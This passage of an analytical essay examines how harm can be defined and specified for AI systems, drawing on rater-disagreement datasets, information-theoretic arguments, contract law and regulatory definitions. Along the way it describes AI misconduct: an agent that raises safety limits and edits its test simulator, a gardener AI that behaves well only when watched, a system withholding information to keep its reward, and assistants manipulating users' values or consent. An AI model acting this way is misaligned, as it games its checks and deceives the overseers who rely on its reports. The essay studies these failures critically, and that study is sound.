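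Ignoring every adapted preference would also be a mistake. Patients who rate their disability as less bad than the public does may have found new activities they value, and treating their contentment as a symptom would be insulting. One way to tell the cases apart is to offer the missing option again, with help and time to try it. If the residents go back to the garden and enjoy it, being kept indoors was probably harming them even after they stopped complaining. If they decline, the result is less clear, because they may have lost confidence rather than interest.

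### Disagreement between raters

Even at a single moment, people disagree about what is harmful. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104, each of whom had rated every conversation. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias and other problems. The majority disagreed with an expert's label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe.

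Some disagreements between raters correlate with their backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote of the whole group marks the reply as unsafe, but a vote of the White raters alone would not.

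Such gaps don't mean that background usually predicts a person's judgement. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI, mostly borderline ones, from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. The figures for traits were bound to be small, because most of the variation was between requests. Men and liberals tended to give lower ratings. The result for liberals is surprising, because research on concept creep found that they tend to have broader concepts of harm.

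Other datasets show a similar level of disagreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 responses about AI-generated images and found an agreement of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports the same figure for a DICES dataset, and a weak link with demographics. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their safety labels better than demographic groups do, but are expensive to measure. A panel balanced by race, age and gender is therefore a reasonable start, but it may leave out many views.

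### Labels that change over time

Automatic labels for the same text can change over time. Perspective API is an online tool that scores how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers have often used it to compare language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 text prompts in February 2023 that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

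They also rescored the output of 37 language models on a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The proportion of toxic output changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Anyone comparing a new model's score with an old model's published score might have misjudged which was less toxic.

The fall in toxic prompts goes in the opposite direction to concept creep, but it doesn't show that the public became more tolerant. The tool's developers retrain it to correct weaknesses and biases, and may do so without announcing it. Freezing the tool would have kept scores comparable, but researchers can't freeze a tool that someone else controls. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close at the end of 2026.

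Individual people are inconsistent too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, repeating some cases within and between sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. Some seemed to adopt a simpler way of deciding, while others varied more randomly.

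A system that updated its values after every new answer would learn partly from answers people gave while tired or inattentive. The researchers think it should follow changes of mind that come from reflection, but choices alone are poor evidence of why someone changed her mind.

### Freezing the definition

A designer could freeze the definition of harm at release. This keeps scores comparable from year to year and, in Nora's case, protects her from the camera. But the definition then can't take account of moral learning, and it would preserve any mistaken views people held at the time. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the system will keep him one, and if he later recovers, it will try to change him back.

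Freezing people's initial values doesn't even remove the incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial values encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by an ambition he no longer has.

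### Updating it by a public procedure

The definition could instead change only when a public body revises it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a technical version in which an AI generates several possible decisions, a "jury" of reward models representing different stakeholders ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, developers can update the system without repeating the most expensive parts of its training.

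Revisions would have to continue for as long as people use the system. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) repeats a point by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith that a set of answers representing today's range of views may not represent the range later. Revisions also make scores harder to compare. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. A care home could similarly apply the old and new definitions to the same past incidents to see how much of a change in its score came from the definition.

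The more serious objection is that the system can influence the people who revise its definition. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining may not help someone whose values a system has already changed, because she may ask it to carry on. Including jurors who have never used the system would reduce this risk, unless the system has changed the opinions of everyone around them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines value change across whole populations rather than one user at a time, which is the right scale for this problem. Even so, a public procedure is better than letting the definition follow people's current views automatically, because critics can see who changed the definition and object.

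### Using the views people would hold on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. This would exclude the values Nora gets from a year of frightening stories, and it would allow for moral progress. It would also discount her present dislike of cameras if that dislike rested on a mistake.

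However, nobody can observe what Nora would think after ideal reflection, so designers would have to predict it, and could easily attribute their own opinions to her. Her answer might also depend on whether she thought first about privacy or about falls. By Paul's argument, she may not be able to learn what living with a camera is like just by thinking about it, and living with one would change her. Carroll and colleagues also object that even if we identify the right values, maximising them can involve changing the person so that she no longer holds them, as with the poet.

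### Requiring consent to influence

Consent can distinguish the stroke patient from the conspiracy theorist, even though their scores are identical. The patient may hate the exercises but agree to them because he wants to walk, whereas Bob never agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and could reasonably ask for help with that. Such wishes can't be expressed directly in Carroll and colleagues' model because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another, though Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores.

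An objector can reply that a system might influence the consent itself. After a year of stories, Nora would probably sign a consent form for the camera. If the experience is transformative, she can't fully know in advance what she is agreeing to. People also change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to help her buy some. Whether the assistant helps or refuses, it goes against an instruction she gave freely. A system also can't ask permission every time, because almost any conversation can slightly change what someone cares about.

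### Penalising influence on values

A system could lose points for changing people's values. If it scores Nora's life by her values at the time, a penalty of more than 3 points for changing them makes plan 1 better than plan 2. To apply the penalty, it has to estimate how her values would have developed without the system's influence. She might have come to want a camera anyway after a friend's fall. The default in the harm formulas presents the same difficulty.

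The penalty would also discourage teaching and therapy, which often succeed by changing what people want. Designers could exempt changes a person agreed to in advance, but the problems with consent would apply to the exemption too. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a person's values must develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

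They also propose allowing influence if every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out both plans for Nora's camera, because her present values rate them below doing nothing. It also stops a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if the numbers are the same for the stroke patient, it stops the system from starting his physiotherapy too.

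## Specifying harm without a complete definition

Every way of updating a definition of harm starts from an existing definition, and all the candidates so far have gaps. Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in January 2025 that gaps are unavoidable, because any specification contains less information about harm than a complete one would need. A specification is anything that determines what a system treats as harm, such as a list, a set of labelled examples or a written rule.

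### Young's argument

The argument relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes it as the average information we need to determine the value of a random variable. Suppose that 20 of the last 100 events at the care home were harmful, and we pick one event at random. Let O be whether it was harmful. The entropy of O is

H(O) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

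One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 100 events had been harmful, the entropy would be 0, because there would be nothing to find out.

Let S be the specification's verdict on the event. The conditional entropy H(O|S) is the average uncertainty about harm that remains once we know that verdict. The mutual information is the amount by which the verdict reduces our uncertainty:

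I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S)

Suppose the home treats an event as harmful if a carer filed an incident form, and carers filed forms for 10 of the 20 harmful events and for nothing else. Every event with a form was harmful, but so were 10 of the 90 events without one, so H(O|S) is about 0.45 bits. The forms provide about 0.27 bits of information, a little over a third of the entropy.

Young claims that I(O;S) is less than H(O) for every specification, or equivalently that H(O|S) is always above zero. Young's reason is that harm is external to the specification, so what counts as harm doesn't depend on what the designers wrote down.

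This reason isn't good enough. Suppose a table lists all 100 events and correctly marks each one as harmful or harmless. Anyone who looks up an event in the table knows whether it was harmful, so H(O|S) is 0 and no information is lost. Harm is as external to the table as it was to the incident forms, so being external doesn't by itself cause a loss of information.

A short rule can classify infinitely many things. For example, "A whole number is even if it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" never gives a wrong answer. So the argument still fails even if the number of possible cases is infinite. Philosophers haven't found a rule like that for harm, but that is a fact about harm and doesn't follow from information theory.

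Mutual information is also an odd measure of whether a specification is complete. If someone swapped every label in the table, marking harmful events harmless and vice versa, the mutual information would still be 0.72 bits, because we could recover the truth by reversing the labels. But a system that followed the table would allow the harmful events and avoid the harmless ones.

Two weaker claims still hold. The first is about what a system can observe. Suppose two residents sit silently in their chairs all afternoon. One is contented and the other is desperately lonely, but the assistant has identical data on them. No specification that uses only those data can classify both correctly, however well its writers understand loneliness. Here H(O|S) really is above zero, and better wording wouldn't help. New data might, such as reports from a carer who asks the residents how they are.

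The other claim is that no specification can match everyone's idea of harm when people's ideas conflict. This is true, but it does not show that nobody's idea of harm can be written down. The majority of raters disagreed with an expert on 34% of the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied. Any single set of labels must contradict either the majority or the expert on each of those conversations, so its error rates against the two must add up to at least 34%. A longer table could record both opinions, but the system would still have to act on one of them.

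### How much information a safe objective needs

Even if a complete table is possible in principle, it might be far too long to write. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist, so their result doesn't apply to an objective that scores an agent on imitating what a human would do.

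One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because its changes to the software would hardly ever be accepted.

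The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix any particular failure, but think that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a safe objective must contain:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(t, q)

Here r\* is the designer's true scoring of outcomes and r̂ is the proxy that she gives the agent. The threshold t is the lowest average score that counts as safe. The number q is roughly how well the agent would do if it optimised an objective that had nothing to do with her wishes. D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

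D(t, q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

For each outcome, we estimate how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The highest of these probabilities is p. If p is small, telling the agent about one safe outcome helps little, because the agent probably won't be able to bring it about. The designer then needs a long list of alternatives, and its length grows with 1/p.

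If t is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's wishes. That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical photograph.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for the software agent. They say one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, D depends on how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than a full description takes. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough. Identifying a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

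They might be that rare among all possible sequences of data, since hardly any random sequence would describe a working electricity grid. However, an agent could learn what a working grid looks like by observing one. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the outcomes within the agent's reach give no information about what the designer wants. Real environments contain many clues about what people want. The care home, for example, has handrails on its stairs and a lock on its medicine cupboard because people there want to avoid falls and poisonings.

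The theorem also assumes that an agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. An agent that had learned that falling downstairs is bad would have no idea whether falling off a ladder is bad. In an extension of the theorem, Marklund and colleagues sort outcomes into groups whose members are all equally good, so that the agent can generalise within a group but not between groups. They argue that generalising in this way is unlikely to help much, but their argument assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

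That seems wrong for broad groups. A month can pass without an injury at the home in countless ways, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them, so p would be close to 1 and the lower limit close to 0. But this group also includes months when every resident is sedated, so its members are not equally good. The groups have to be narrow enough to exclude such cases, and nobody knows how many groups a designer would need. The theorem makes the worry about unlisted failures precise, but its alarming numbers depend on assumptions that few real cases satisfy.

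*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also derives a lower bound and concludes that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks. It recommends choosing which tasks matter and letting public policy set how closely an AI must agree with people on each. This seems sensible, because an assistant that plans the home's menus can use a much rougher definition of harm than one that adjusts residents' medication.

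### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues from philosophy rather than information theory that a fixed specification is not enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable, acts more independently and meets new situations. This conclusion is more modest than Young's. Spizzirri accepts that people can specify values and that current methods make AI systems more helpful and less harmful.

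1. Facts about what people choose can't determine what they ought to choose.
2. Human values are plural and often have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them completely.
3. Any fixed description of values will fit badly in the situations that the AI's own activity creates.
4. The known remedies for each of these problems fail because of the other two.

Therefore a system that optimises a fixed specification will drift away from human values, and the danger grows with its capability.

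Premise 1 comes from David Hume, who observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Spizzirri applies this to the ratings developers collect. The recorded choice of reply A over reply B is the same whether the person is expressing a deep moral commitment or a passing whim, copying other people, or misreading the question.

Researchers can investigate some of this uncertainty empirically, for example by asking a rater again to find out whether she misread the question. Hume's point applies only to what remains after they have learned everything about her reasons. At that stage designers can adopt a value, such as that pain is bad, and use data to find out what causes pain. Spizzirri objects that this moves the gap between facts and values instead of closing it, because the adopted value is itself a normative commitment. That is right, but medicine also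 makes a normative commitment when it adopts health as its aim. Premise 1 shows that someone has to choose the values and defend them, but not that the choice will be a bad one.

Designers who appealed to moral truth would still have to choose. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but Spizzirri points out that they disagree about what those facts are and have no agreed way to check. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that moral truths result from a rational procedure, so a designer could build in the procedure and leave the content open. But there are several rival procedures, and designers can't tell from data on behaviour which is correct.

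Premise 2 comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no correct rate of exchange between them. Nora's privacy and safety may conflict in this way. If so, an objective that gives each a weight misrepresents both. A designer could instead keep separate scores and reject only plans that are worse than another plan on every score. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually pick one of the remaining plans, which requires hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.

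The reply is weaker than it seems, because if two plans really are incommensurable, neither is better, and a system that picks either one makes no mistake by Berlin's standards. People have to make such choices too. Spizzirri makes this point when defending a system that keeps revising its values, arguing that it must still act and that settling each conflict in context is "all that humans manage". The same defense should apply to a system with a fixed specification, provided that it can also take account of context. Pluralism is a stronger objection to averaging raters' votes, because an average can hide that anyone lost.

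Premise 3 extends the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can tell what an action leaves unchanged. Spizzirri's best example is consent. Developers train an assistant to get users' approval before doing anything important. Over time it builds an emotional rapport with users, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time. When the developers wrote the rule, they had no reason to distinguish approval the assistant had cultivated from any other approval.

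The natural response is to keep updating the specification, which Spizzirri calls partly correct. The objection is that retraining a model every month only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system optimises until the next update. Changing the model's parameters continuously doesn't help if the objective stays the same. According to Spizzirri, a system avoids this problem only if its interactions with people can revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective.

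This proposal has the same problem as letting an assistant follow Nora's changing values. If contact with people can change a system's objective, the system may be able to influence what they teach it, and people with bad intentions may teach it badly. Spizzirri admits both risks but expects them to be manageable, because observers can watch a system's values develop as psychologists watch children's. That comparison is optimistic, because children develop slowly and among adults who are stronger and more experienced, which may not be true of an advanced AI.

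Premise 4 is meant to show that the three problems are worse in combination. For example, keeping separate scores for privacy and safety might deal with pluralism, but the scores become obsolete if the system changes what privacy means. Spizzirri describes this as a pattern among known remedies and concedes that someone may find a fixed specification that avoids all three problems. The paper also cites findings by Lynch and colleagues (2025) that AI models with tools and the ability to act for themselves misbehaved far more often than standard tests had suggested. These findings are a reason to distrust those tests, but they aren't evidence that the fixed objective caused the misbehaviour, since the study didn't compare fixed objectives with the open kind that Spizzirri recommends.

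Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring. An assistant that only answers call buttons could be such a tool. One that plans staffing, buys equipment and talks to residents all day is much closer to the systems the argument is about.

### Gaps in contracts and laws

People have always had to give instructions that don't cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but economists and lawyers gave up on that ideal decades ago.

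Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this simple promise is incomplete, because the parties presumably don't mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Contracts leave things out because nobody thought of them, because drafting takes time, or because no court could check whether they had happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each of these reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, for instance, nobody foresaw that it would keep circling the same targets and never finish the race.

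The parties to a contract may also leave a gap deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate, or rely on a court to fill in the missing term. A developer must similarly decide whether to delay a system until its reward is better or release it and revise the reward afterwards. The care home's manager might reasonably leave the rules about bedroom cameras unfinished until residents have had a chance to discuss them, as long as the assistant can't install any in the meantime.

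Incomplete contracts work because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down, such as a requirement that food be fit to eat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can use law and custom as people do. For example, a new carer's contract may not mention telling a resident that her husband is dead, but the carer would still know to be tactful and whom to ask.

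Legislators use open-ended words for the same reason. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of general words and thought that judges had to use discretion in the unclear cases. A law that requires care homes to take "reasonable care" leaves much more to judges, but their decisions gradually make it more definite. If a court holds that an unlit staircase was unreasonable, other homes learn that they probably have to light theirs.

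The comparison partly answers Young and Spizzirri, since contracts and laws prevent a great deal of harm without defining it completely. But it has limits. A court usually acts after the damage, when it can order compensation but could not put right a catastrophe. Judges hear a tiny fraction of disputes, whereas one assistant may make more decisions in a day than a court makes in a century. And a carer already shares most of the home's background assumptions on her first shift.

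A worker has interests of her own, so an employer has to give her a reason to do the job well. Although a designer chooses an AI's goal, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a similar conflict arises once the system's stated reward differs from what people want. A system that expected its designer to rewrite its reward might even withhold information to keep the one it had, and planned renegotiation works badly if the system controls what the designer knows.

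### Lists, ratings, principles and experts

Developers need some way to specify harm while these questions remain open. They can assess each method by whether it covers unforeseen cases, uses data the system can get, remains reliable under optimisation and keeps the same meaning over time.

A list of prohibited harms has a fixed meaning but misses unforeseen cases, as a closed list of injuries would at the care home. Spizzirri cites a 2026 proof by Szasz that no finite description of forbidden behaviour can capture what we mean to forbid in sufficiently open-ended tasks. This suggests that a capable optimiser could find behaviour that we meant to forbid but the description allows. A list therefore works best for a few terrible acts that almost never have a good justification, such as giving instructions for making nerve gas.

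Ratings cover much more but are easier to exploit, as the experiments with users' approval showed. In Spizzirri's terms, optimisation itself makes the ratings outdated, because it leads the system to replies that were not in the scoring model's training data.

Written principles are easier to inspect. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describe how the companies want their models to behave, so outsiders can read them and object. The model must then apply general language to particular cases, much as a judge does. Spizzirri argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states a conflict between the two, which training then settles with hidden weights. This is a fair criticism of a bare slogan. A longer document can rank the principles and include worked examples, though it will still leave hard cases to the model's judgement.

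It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned the principles that its developers wrote. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) distinguishes two ways this learning can fail. Young imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens full of native plants. Alpha misunderstands what they mean by beauty and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what they want but prefers plain grass because it is less work, so it plants native flowers whenever it expects a visit and lets the grass take over afterwards.

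The mutual information between Alpha's goal and its owner's goal is low, but Alpha's behaviour always reflects its own goal. Beta's behaviour reflects its goal only when nobody is watching. A clearer specification would fix Alpha but not Beta, because Beta already has accurate information about what its owner wants. Beta's owner would do better to check on it unannounced. Young acknowledges that nobody can yet measure these quantities in a large language model, because researchers have no direct access to its goals. The distinction still matters because even a perfect definition of harm would prevent only Alpha's kind of failure.

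Developers can also ask experts to write the criteria for marking a model's answers, as OpenAI asked doctors to do for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. For the carer who asks how much paracetamol would be dangerous, a panel might award 5 points for giving the correct limit and 3 for saying what to do after an overdose, and deduct 6 for refusing to answer. Unlike a count of harmful replies, these criteria reward useful answers and penalise needless refusals. They are also specific enough for different markers to apply in the same way.

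Expert criteria also have weaknesses. Doctors can write them only for the conversations they see, and a model trained on the scores may learn to mention everything doctors usually reward, even when a short answer would be kinder. Clinicians also disagree, as they did about depression in the DSM-5 trials, and deciding what to say to a distressed person is probably harder than diagnosing one. Their training gives them less authority on whether a frightened patient should hear the whole truth right away than on what an overdose does to the liver.

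### How public bodies define AI harm

Regulators need a definition that many organisations can apply. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, so psychological harm counts, but "significant" is an open-ended word of the kind that Hart described. Suppose a companion chatbot makes a lonely man feel guilty whenever he tries to log off. The harm is surely not significant if he loses an hour's sleep, but it may well be if he stops seeing his friends for a year, and regulators and courts will have to decide where the line falls between the two.

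The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 to help governments report AI incidents. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to certain kinds of harm, including injury or harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological injury presumably belongs under health. The definition would then cover Priya's nightmares after the lorry crash, but it less clearly covers Dan's terror, which left him healthy.

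The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a framework for people who study records of AI incidents. It defines AI harm as harm, or potential harm, that an entity experiences and that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. This definition leaves "harm" itself undefined, and CSET states that it doesn't want to impose a single interpretation. The framework divides harm into tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, and intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no material or physical effect.

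CSET's common categories include harm to physical health or safety, financial loss, property damage, detrimental content, bias, and violations of privacy or rights. Its summary of the framework doesn't name psychological harm, though users can add their own categories. By CSET's definitions, a broken leg from the lorry crash would be tangible and Priya's nightmares would be intangible, because nobody else can observe them. This distinction is about how easily we can detect a harm, not how bad it is, and Priya might prefer a broken leg to a year of nightmares.

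CSET notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse, so a developer who used the framework to score a system would be tempted to count only tangible harm. The system could then improve its score by replacing visible harm with harm that inspectors can't see, as when the care-home assistant keeps unsteady residents in their chairs.

The framework does help with comparison over time. Users have to write down how they have adapted it, so a later researcher can see whether a rise in recorded harm came from a new category. It also separates harm that happened from harm that might have happened, so if an assistant nearly gives a resident the wrong drug, the event is recorded but not counted as an injury. A minor theft and a ruined life could each count as one tangible harm, because the framework doesn't yet grade harm by severity, though CSET plans to add this.

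### Systems that ask

A system with an incomplete definition of harm could try to learn what the definition leaves out. Researchers have studied this as an assistance game, in which an AI system tries to learn a person's utility function from her while helping her. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that agents should ask their designers about outcomes the agents are unsure of. Their theorem assumes that the designer supplies all her information before the agent starts, so an agent that can ask questions while it works needs less information in advance.

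Suppose the assistant hears a noise from a resident's room at night and could send a carer in to check. The visit is worth 5 to the resident if she would welcome it and −40 if she would hate the intrusion. Let p be the assistant's probability that she would welcome it. Sending the carer has an expected utility of 5p − 40(1 − p), and doing nothing has a utility of 0. The assistant could also ask her over the intercom and send the carer only if she agrees. The disturbance of being asked has a utility of −1, so if she answers truthfully, asking has an expected utility of 5p − 1.

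Asking is best whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.975. At 0.9, asking is worth 3.5 and sending the carer without asking is worth only 0.5, because the one-in-ten chance of a serious intrusion almost cancels the benefit. But if the intercom is likely to wake her, and the penalty for asking is 4, asking is best only when p is between 0.8 and 0.9, so a system that ignored this penalty would wake people too often.

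The burden on staff grows with the number of doubtful decisions. If the assistant faces 50 a day for each of 40 residents, it will ask 2,000 questions a day, and at 20 seconds each, answering them will take more than 11 hours. Staff who are asked that often will start agreeing without reading, so the assistant will learn little from their approval. The manager could tell it to ask only about serious or irreversible harm, but she would need a rough definition of serious harm to write that instruction.

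Sometimes the assistant has no suitable person to ask. It can't ask the resident with dementia whether she wants to hear the truth about her husband, because the question would itself give her the news. Her daughter might answer for her, but may be thinking partly of her own distress. In an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone. The assistant needs a safe default for such cases, and the dispute about harm formulas showed how much depends on the choice of default.

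A system also has to recognise when it is unsure. If the assistant is 99% confident that residents like being checked at night, it won't ask them, even if it is wrong. Spizzirri regards assistance games as a real improvement on fixed objectives, but objects that they assume a person has a utility function and leave the system uncertain only about which one. If Nora's values don't fit on a single scale, her answers will look inconsistent, and the assistant may treat a real conflict between her values as noise and average it out.

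Where asking is impractical, designers can limit how hard a system optimises. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that loses points for moving too far from a harmless starting policy. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes is enough for some proxy, with some degree of restraint, to do better on average than the starting policy. Developers already use similar methods when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from its earlier version, or stop its training early. The theorem doesn't determine how much restraint is right in a given case, and restraint can also prevent improvements. A care-home assistant that always stays close to current practice will avoid emptying the home or overloading the carers with forms, but it will miss that half the residents' falls come from a sleeping pill nobody had questioned.
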